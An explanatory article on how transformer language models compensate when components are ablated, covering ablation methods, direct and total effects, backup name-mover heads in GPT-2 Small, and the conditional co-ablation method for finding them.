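# Compensation after ablation in language models: backup pathways with fixed weights and recovery through further training

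## Ablation, and how its effects are measured

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that are learned in training. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks with a stack of similar layers. To learn what one part of a network does, researchers switch it off, which is called ablation, and see how the prediction changes. The prediction often changes less than the part's own contribution would suggest, because the rest of the network partly compensates.

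A model can compensate for an ablation while its weights stay fixed. A researcher overwrites the output of one part of the model during a forward pass, a single run from input text to prediction. Later parts then receive a different input and compute a different output, some of which replaces what was lost. Once the researcher removes the ablation, the model is exactly as it was before. This compensation is usually called self-repair. It is also called the Hydra effect, a name McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) chose in *The Hydra Effect* after they saw one attention layer become more important when they ablated another.

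When training continues after the removal, each step adjusts the remaining weights to lower the prediction error, and parts that never performed the lost function can come to perform it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation steps (a kind of rescaling) from the GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019. Removing all the steps at once broke the models beyond repair, but removing them one at a time worked. The error typically jumped after each removal, and a short period of further training lowered it again.

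Unlike a response to training, a fixed-weight response has to come from machinery that the trained network already contains. In practice the two overlap, because the rest of the network responds as soon as a part is ablated, before the first training step. The score after retraining is therefore not enough to tell how much each process contributed.

### The parts of a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, and every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. At layer $l$ and token position $t$ it follows the rule

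$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l,$$

where $z$ is the stream, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Nothing in this scheme overwrites anything. A later layer can get rid of earlier information only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some units do exactly that.

An attention layer consists of heads that run in parallel. Each head takes information from the stream at some token positions and adds it to the stream at another, which is the only way one word of a prompt can influence the prediction at a different word. Most software joins the heads' results together and multiplies them by one large matrix. This is equivalent to adding up a separate output from each head, so one can remove a single head and leave the others in the layer unchanged. An MLP layer works on each position separately.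 Each of its neurons adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, and Meta's Llama-7B has 11,008. The word "component" covers anything that adds its output to the stream, from a whole attention or MLP layer down to a single head or neuron.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is only meaningful relative to the others. Researchers therefore either subtract the average logit first or measure the difference between the logits of two tokens, such as a correct name and an incorrect one.

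Normalisation complicates this addition. Before each layer, and again before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while the simpler RMSNorm divides by their root mean square. Because the divisor depends on everything in the stream, removing one component slightly changes how much all the others count in the final sum.

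### Ways of taking a component out

Li and Janson (2024) write in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that an ablation should replace the value of one component with a value that carries no information about the input, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. These requirements don't specify which value to use. A transformer has no setting that means "absent", as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so researchers have to choose a replacement value.

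Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces its use on attention heads to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early Google language model, and found that most mattered little. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average output over a set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, picked at random.

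*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on input $x$ into a constant average $\mu$ and a deviation $\delta(x)$ that varies with the input, which makes these methods easier to compare. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. By the same logic, resampling keeps the average and replaces the deviation with one from an unrelated input.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. Training has fitted the later layers to that constant, so zeroing the head can do great damage even though its output carries no information about the text.

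Li and Janson separate the harm from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that later components needed. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which may look like the signal from a different input or conflict with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training. To estimate how much harm spoofing does, they searched for the constant replacement for each component that least harmed GPT-2 Small's performance on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All of these methods delete the same information, so most of the harm from the standard ablations on this task comes from the replacement. This is one task on one small model, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt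 on any single ablation score.

The methods have no fixed order of harshness. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation more aggressive, because a cut-down model had to keep more components to perform well when the removed ones were set to zero. *Through the Looking Glass* reports the opposite in one case. When everything except a chosen set of components was replaced, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in only 3% with resampled values. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all three methods as uncalibrated points on a single axis, the strength of the remaining signal. The choice of method also changes how much repair an experiment finds. With resampling, a single random replacement can be atypical, so McGrath and colleagues drew theirs from 15 alternative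 prompts and averaged.

The ablations above act on an activation, which exists only during one forward pass. One can also set the component's weights to zero or delete the component from the architecture. Before any further training, both have the same effect as zero ablation. A deleted head adds nothing to the residual stream on any input, and neither does a head whose output matrix is all zeros, because multiplying by that matrix is the head's last step. If an entire layer is removed, the residual stream continues past that point unchanged.

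The ways of removing a head have different effects once training resumes. If only the output matrix is zero, the head still computes something internally, so the training signal on that matrix is not zero, and the next update can start to rebuild the head from its surviving input weights. If every weight in the head is zero, the training signal is also zero and the weights stay there. A deleted head cannot return, so any function that recovers must be carried out elsewhere in the model. When a function reappears after retraining, the first thing to check is whether the original head was able to regrow.

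### Direct and total effect

A component can influence a prediction by pushing the right logit up itself, or by supplying something that later components use. McGrath and colleagues borrowed the terms for this from the theory of causal inference. Let $Y$ be the logit of interest, $Z$ the component, $z'$ the replacement value and $M$ all the other components, with clean values $m$ from the undisturbed run. Then

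$$\text{total effect} = Y(Z = z') - Y_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{direct effect} = Y(Z = z',\, M = m) - Y_{\text{clean}}.$$

Researchers measure the total effect by replacing the component's output and letting everything downstream recompute. They measure the direct effect by making the same replacement but holding every other component at its clean output, so the change can reach the logit only through the residual stream.

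Transformers allow a shortcut for computing the direct effect. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is linear, so if the normalisation divisor is kept from the clean run, the correct token's logit splits into one term per component, plus a constant. Multiplying a component's output by the correct token's unembedding row gives its term. This method is called direct logit attribution. The term itself is also commonly called the "direct effect", meaning what the component adds to the logit in the intact model, so a head with a direct effect of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit.

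The shortcut introduces error. Baroni and colleagues compared it with subtracting the component and recomputing the normalisation, for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. The two methods differed by about 49% of the average size of the effect. In their normalisation-free GPT-2 the difference was zero, so the error comes from the normalisation step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore ranks heads by their individual attributions but does not assume that these add up to the true effect of an intervention.

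Direct effects also miss much of what early components do. A head that moves information to an intermediate word has no direct effect on the prediction at the last word, even if the model does much worse without it. McGrath and colleagues found large total effects and almost no direct effect in early layers. Ahmad and colleagues add that direct-effect attribution gets less reliable with distance from the unembedding, and they argue that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

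When the total effect of an ablation is smaller than its direct effect, something downstream must have moved the logit in the opposite direction from the direct effect. Naively, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a component removes what it adds to the logit and may also break later components that relied on its output.

### The self-repair formula

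Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn that discrepancy into a number:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit under ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. Take their example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. After resampling from an unrelated text, the head's new direct effect is close to zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is about −0.5. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes elsewhere made good three fifths of the loss.

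The sign needs some care, as a few more made-up cases show.

| Head's direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no net response downstream |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | partial compensation |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | overcorrection: the model does better without the head |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | compensation for a head that opposed the token |

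If a head helped the prediction, a negative value means that later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair; it is the extra harm one would naively expect. If a head pushed the correct logit down, a negative value indicates compensation.

Rushing and Nanda break the formula's total down further, into the summed changes in direct effect of all downstream heads and MLP layers, plus a remainder for the altered normalisation divisor. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use the same accounting with a "no-response baseline", the output one would get if only the damaged heads' contributions changed. In one experiment they cut the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, to 4-bit precision, with deliberately poor calibration. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution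 but the output fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up for 1.16 logits. Although the experimenters changed some weights, this belongs with the fixed-weight cases because no training followed and the rest of the network responded with the weights it already had.

A positive number doesn't identify the cause. A later head may have begun to promote the answer, or a later neuron may now oppose it less, and either change can produce the same sum. Percentages can also be misleading, because most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, and dividing by a direct effect near zero produces absurd ratios. Rushing and Nanda therefore report many of their results on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect is highest.

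The subtraction also requires both runs to use the same weights. After retraining, every component's contribution may have shifted, including for reasons unrelated to the removal. Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2 Small and trained it for 300 more steps, after which its prediction loss on held-out web text was 3.080. A control model given the same training with nothing removed reached 3.013, so the removal raised the loss by about 0.067. Longer training did not close this gap. Comparing the ablated model only with the original, whose loss was 3.101, would have missed the harm.

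Even with the weights fixed, ablating components one at a time can understate their importance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, consider a primary component, which carries a behaviour in the intact model, and a backup component, which matters little until the primary is removed. Either component looks unimportant when ablated alone, because the backup compensates for the loss of the primary and the primary still works without the backup. A fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in measurements of the intact model, so finding one requires ablating the primary first and then testing which other components have begun to matter.

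## Backup attention heads in the indirect-object task

Researchers found backup components by accident while studying how a small model completes one kind of sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the one giving. They generated the prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They then measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

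### How the model finds the name

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. A circuit is a set of components that together cause a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this rule that contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to work backwards from the output. Path patching replaces one head's output with the output it produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names instead. It holds the other heads at their original outputs and measures how much the margin changes. This change includes the head's direct effect and any effect it has through MLP layers.

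Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out for raising the margin. These heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" at the last word of the prompt, taking most of their information from that position, and copy the name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

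Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to the same name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge against confident mistakes, and later researchers described their behaviour as copy suppression.

The name movers pick "Mary" over "John" because of four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). These take information from the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from that name. Their signal has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first stood. Wang and colleagues fed in altered versions of each part and found that the margin followed a simple formula:

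$$\text{margin} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}.$$

Each variable is 1 when its part of the signal is intact and −1 when it is inverted. The identity variable can also be 0, for an unrelated name. Position affects the model's preference more than twice as much as identity does. When both parts are inverted, the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it prefers "Mary" when both are intact.

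The S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, using information from heads that record each token's predecessor.

### How the backups turned up

Most roles in the circuit had several heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names, and the margin fell by only 5%.

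Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching on the ablated model. Heads that had contributed little before the ablation now supplied most of the correct name's advantage. They named eight of these heads backup name movers, choosing those with no other role in the circuit and an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. The eight are grouped by how their contributions changed after the ablation, and they don't share a single mechanism. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

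Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation with 96 prompts from one template, setting the name movers' outputs to zero. The margin fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. They also measured how much each group of heads directly added to the margin.

| Contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
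| Total margin, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The contribution of the eight named backups rose by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads by 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the heads' response. The other half includes the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues also found that both opposed the correct name less after the ablation, and that one began to favour it. Part of the compensation is therefore weaker opposition. A further claim is that the backups themselves oppose a signal and do so less when it disappears.

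When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in steps of 25%, the backup heads' outputs grew steadily, and after full ablation they were 15% larger than in the intact model. The backups' direct contribution to the margin roughly tripled, so much of the change must be in the content of their outputs and only a little in the size. One backup, head 6 in layer 10, already attended to the correct name in the intact model but added only 0.07 to the margin, compared with 0.21 after the name movers were ablated.

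### Why ablating one head at a time misses them

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits for a task, combined like a logical OR, so that either one is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who ablates them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Wang and colleagues used this example to explain why a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out half of the components that produce it.

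The heads in GPT-2 Small partly follow this pattern. Gong and colleagues summed the damage from ablating each head separately and compared the total with the damage from ablating the heads together.

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate drops in margin | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas the effects of a random set of the same size roughly add up. But about half of the original margin remains after the joint ablation. If the two groups formed a true OR, removing both would have eliminated the margin, so other components must also contribute to the answer.

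*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to the theory of causation that ablation experiments assume. In the account formalised by the philosopher David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if the event happens when the cause is present and would not have happened without it. Ablation tests the second condition. When an outcome has several sufficient causes, which philosophers call overdetermination, removing any one of them would not have prevented it, so each fails the test. Mueller notes that Lewis considered this kind of dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary. A head may therefore be one of the causes of the answer even if ablating it changes nothing.

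Dormant backups differ slightly from strict overdetermination, in which both causes act at once, like two identical circuits running in parallel. A dormant backup does little until the primary is gone, which philosophers usually call preemption. This makes fully dormant heads harder to find, because they make no direct contribution, unlike a head that is already writing the answer, whose contribution is visible even if removing the head does not hurt performance.

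The last event in a chain also need not depend on the first, even when each event depends on the one before it. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives by ducking. Yet the hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, ablating the name movers causes the backups to respond, and the answer then depends on their response, but the answer is much the same with or without the ablation.

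Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which they call completeness. Let $F$ be the average margin, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, meaning that the circuit and the full model should respond alike to the same damage. A simplified circuit without the backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's margin. The 26-head circuit was off by 0.46, so on this measure leaving the backups out looked like an improvement. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads exposed the simplified circuit as incomplete.

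The 26-head circuit passed those tests but failed a harder one, in which a search for the worst subsets found scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. The list of eight backups is therefore probably incomplete, which matters for any method that treats it as ground truth.

### Conditional co-ablation

Backup heads were discovered by accident, and Gong and colleagues developed a method to search for them, conditional co-ablation (CoAx). It measures how much ablating a head changes the model's output, first in the intact model and then with the primary heads already removed. The heads whose effect grows the most are the likely backups.

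Let $S$ be the set of primary heads, $u$ a candidate, $z_0$ the logits of the intact model and $z_A$ the logits after ablating a set $A$. The two effects of the candidate are

$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}.$$

Each is a list of changes, one per token in the vocabulary. To reduce such a list $v$ to a single number, CoAx takes its variance, weighted by the probabilities $p_i$ that the intact model gives to the tokens, and averages over the prompts:

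$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

Subtracting the mean removes any shift common to all logits. The weights make a change to a plausible token count for more than a change to an implausible one. The score is the growth in this number:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

A dormant backup gets a high score because its effect is small at first and large later. An irrelevant head scores near zero because it has little effect either time, and a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. The calculation needs no labelled answers or gradients. Scoring the 141 candidates in GPT-2 Small takes 283 runs over the set of prompts, plus the intact run.

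The case for the second measurement rests on a small constructed example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$ are both active, with activations $a_b = a_n = 1$, and the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,]\,w,$$

where $w$ is the contribution that produces the answer. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating $b$ does nothing, ablating $n$ does nothing, and the gradient with respect to either is zero. No score computed from these measurements can tell the two heads apart. Once $q = 0$, the bracket equals $a_b$. Ablating $b$ now removes $w$ entirely, while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

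A second proof shows what the change in a head's effect contains. Let $\delta z_A = z_0 - z_A$ be the effect of ablating any set $A$. Then

$$\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u = \delta z_{S \cup \{u\}} - \delta z_S - \delta z_u,$$

which is the damage from ablating everything together minus the damage from ablating the primaries and the candidate separately. With one primary this is an ordinary interaction between two heads. With three, it is the sum of seven interactions: three between the candidate and a single primary, three with a pair of primaries, and one with all three. CoAx measures this sum directly without working out each term. The interactions can cancel one another, however, and then a head that interacts strongly with individual primaries may still show little change.

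### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method by giving it the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
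| AtP* GradDrop, the best intact-model attribution score | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Similarity to the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| CoAx, the growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |
| Change in direct contribution to the margin | 0.971 |
| Ratio of the two ablation effects | 0.984 |

AtP* GradDrop estimates each head's importance from gradients, with a correction for effects that cancel. Taking the same before-and-after difference of this gradient score raised its result on this test from 0.665 to 0.938. Comparing the two conditions therefore matters more than the choice of importance measure. A simple ratio of the two ablation effects also beats the default score on this test, though not by a statistically significant amount. Gong and colleagues kept the difference instead of the ratio partly because the proof about interactions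 applies directly to the difference, and partly because dividing by a tiny effect is unstable.

Only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups, so even with an AUC of 0.941, the top of the list includes many other heads. The first eight heads include four of the documented backups, and the first 20 include about six.

Backups are also easier to identify in the intact model than the figure of 0.665 suggests. Looking for heads whose outputs grow and shrink with those of the name movers across prompts raises the figure to 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof concerns measurements of each head on its own and real backups are only partly dormant.

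The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers and looking for heads whose direct effect had grown, and CoAx uses a similar procedure. Gong and colleagues therefore built another list without ablation, by looking for heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which were on the original list. CoAx scored 0.983 at identifying these five heads, while single ablation scored 0.444, which is worse than chance. This makes the result more credible, although the model and task are still the same.

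The ranking evidently depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disturbed. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, overall change in output and depth in the model. When these replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC on new prompts was about 0.40. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but a preference for late layers alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the AUC was still 0.909 when the candidates came only from those layers.

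### Whether the heads it finds do the compensating

A head's effect can grow after an ablation even if the head does not cause the recovery. To test whether a chosen set of heads does, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the ablation. If the margin falls further than it does after the ablation alone, the heads' response was contributing to the recovery.

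Freezing the top eight CoAx heads reduced the margin by 0.90, and freezing the eight documented backups reduced it by 0.57. Freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. So the selected heads contribute to the compensation. But the size of the reduction is a poor guide to which heads are backups, because freezing the top eight heads from AtP* GradDrop reduced the margin by 1.36 even though none of them were documented backups.

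The incompleteness test has a similar weakness. Gong and colleagues used a narrower version than Wang and colleagues did, removing only the name movers. They compared how much this removal lowers the margin in the full model and in a circuit with all heads outside it ablated. The difference was 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding the top eight CoAx heads reduced it to 0.24, slightly better than the 0.30 for the documented circuit, while adding random heads gave 0.50. But adding the eight heads with the largest ablation effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup.

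In a final comparison, Gong and colleagues tested whether removing the name movers and the CoAx heads had the same effect on the model as removing the name movers and the documented backups. The resulting margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced the CoAx heads. They describe the match as close, but the improvement over random heads is modest for a margin that starts at 2.57. The next-token probabilities matched considerably better than with random heads.

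### Other tasks and models

Documented labels for backup heads exist only for this task in GPT-2 Small, so tests elsewhere need a substitute for those labels. Gong and colleagues used the freezing experiment to measure how much each head contributed to compensation, then checked whether heads with higher CoAx scores contributed more. They tested four kinds of primary head in GPT-2 Small, each with three forms of prompt. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so the score gives some information about compensation in general but does not predict it well.

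They also tested eight other models from six families on sequences of random tokens that repeat once. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, which help to predict the second copy from the first. Each method then chose ten more heads to remove. The table shows the resulting drop in performance divided by the drop when the ten extra heads were chosen at random. The last column shows the result when the ten extra heads were the next-strongest induction heads.

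| Model | CoAx | Single ablation | AtP* GradDrop | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
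| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| Average over families | 6.70 | 4.20 | 6.86 | 3.75 |

Ablating the heads CoAx selected did more damage than ablating randomly selected heads in all eight models, and more than ablating the next induction heads in five. CoAx had no clear advantage over AtP* GradDrop, which doesn't use the model with its primary heads removed. The measure is also high for any head that matters for the task, whether or not it was dormant beforehand. These results show that CoAx finds important heads in larger models, but they are weak evidence that those models have backups like the ones in GPT-2 Small.

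The method also requires knowing the primary heads in advance. It can work with an incomplete list, since one of the three name movers was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but wrong entries do more harm than missing ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive, removed each circuit, and ran the same search on what was left. In all four models, the second search found almost nothing that could represent this distinction. It could have missed a backup that was spread thinly over many connections or that appears only on other kinds of text.

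## How widespread compensation is across layers, models and tasks

The best evidence for backup heads comes from one kind of sentence in one small model. Of two broader studies, one ablated whole layers in a larger model and the other ablated single heads on ordinary text. Both found compensation in many places, but it usually made up only part of the loss.

### Whole layers and factual recall

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so nothing had deliberately prepared it for missing parts. The prompts were 1,209 factual statements from the Counterfact dataset, each cut off before the answer. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball".

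For most prompts and layers, the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction was larger than the total effect of ablating it by resampling. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated, so a layer that seemed important by one measure could look minor by the other.

To find where the compensation came from, they ablated one layer at a time and recomputed the direct effects of all the others. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 reduced its direct effect to about zero. The direct effect of attention layer 20 then rose well above its normal level, while those of the other attention layers barely changed. Many MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top prediction, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

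Layer 20 replaced some of the lost logit, but layer 18 may also have supplied information that later layers use. McGrath and colleagues note that separating these two kinds of replacement would need further ablations.

They regarded such examples as largely anecdotal, so they repeated the procedure for every layer and every prompt. For an ablated attention layer $k$ in a model with $L$ layers, they added up the downstream changes:

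$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(m^l).$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the direct effect of an attention layer $a^l$ or an MLP layer $m^l$. The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP in the ablated layer runs after the attention. The total, called the compensatory effect, corresponds to the self-repair formula without its normalisation term.

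In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer normally adds 2 logits to the answer, ablating it lowers the answer's logit by about 0.6. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a line to predict the compensation from the direct effect. Its slope was below 1 at every layer past the thirteenth, so compensation there was incomplete on average. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance, which measures how predictable the compensation was rather than how large.

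The source of the compensation changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, later attention layers supplied much of the response. By layer 22 the MLP layers mattered more, and at layer 23 the response came almost entirely from them. The name "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, therefore fits the earlier ablations better. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the myth is an imperfect match anyway, since sometimes only one head grows and the model usually still loses something.

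The 70% figure comes from short factual prompts in one model. Removing an entire attention layer is also a drastic change, because it affects many heads at once, including heads unrelated to the answer.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda expected that smaller ablations might give cleaner results, so they ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B while it processed 1 million tokens of the Pile, the text collection on which it was trained. They tracked the token that actually came next in the text, whereas McGrath and colleagues had tracked the token that the model considered most likely.

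For many heads, ablation lowered the correct token's logit by less, on average, than the head's direct effect. This was true even of some heads in the last layer, where only the final normalisation step can compensate. The same pattern appeared in two smaller Pythia models, GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B, although some of these tests used less text.

On the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest, the model partly compensated for ablating many of the heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from head to head. Rushing and Nanda say their data contradict simple rules, such as the claim that all late heads are 70% repaired. The 70% from the Chinchilla experiment therefore does not apply to individual heads.

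Rushing and Nanda call self-repair imperfect because, averaged over many tokens, ablating a head still leaves a small but noticeable change in the logit. Self-repair can make ablation underestimate a head's importance by a large fraction. Researchers who use ablation to find circuits will usually still rank the most important heads near the top, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Heads of middling importance are more likely to end up on the wrong side of the cutoff.

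Compensation can be much more complete on a narrow task. GPT-2 Small kept about 89% of its margin on the indirect-object task after Gong and colleagues removed all three name mover heads. This is the best-known example of self-repair, and it seems to be unusually strong.

Self-repair of the same head also varies from token to token. Rushing and Nanda chose four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. Two of them, head 11 in layer 22 and head 6 in layer 20, were partly repaired on average, but on individual tokens the compensation ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's entire direct effect.

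When compensation exceeds the direct effect, ablation improves the prediction. This can happen on particular tokens even if the head is useful overall, so one improved prediction is no reason to think the head is harmful.

The other two heads showed no clear relation between direct effect and damage. This was surprising for head 14 in layer 20, because its direct effect was often substantial. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may compensate for this head almost completely.

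Some of the scatter probably comes from resampling, since McGrath and colleagues saw large differences between random replacements for the same prompt. Measuring each token with many replacements would show how much of the scatter comes from the model itself.

### Functions with little sign of repair

Rushing and Nanda also mention that induction heads, and the previous-token heads they depend on, don't seem to be repaired. They describe this observation as anecdotal and give no measurements. They tentatively suggest that a model needs these basic functions on every prompt, so it may rely on dedicated heads. They also doubt that later layers can easily duplicate a complex circuit, and give the S-inhibition heads from the indirect-object task as an example.

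The paper's own self-repair formula would be a poor test of its claim about previous-token heads. Such a head mainly supplies information to later heads, so its direct effect on the logit is close to zero. Self-repair then equals the change in the logit, and any fall counts as downstream breakage. Suppose another head replaces most of the missing information, so that the logit falls by 0.1 instead of 1. The formula gives −0.1, which looks like a small failure even though the other head prevented most of the damage. A better test would be to ablate the previous-token head while holding the suspected substitute at its normal output, and check whether the logit falls further.

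Induction heads can raise the correct logit directly, so the formula applies to them more naturally. The co-ablation tests that Gong and colleagues ran on eight models are weak evidence of some backup, but several induction heads may always be active and share the work. It is therefore unsettled whether models have true backups for induction.

The most systematic negative result comes from *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, which studies how models distinguish living from non-living things. It used pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which should be followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which should be followed by a thing or a force. It measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns.

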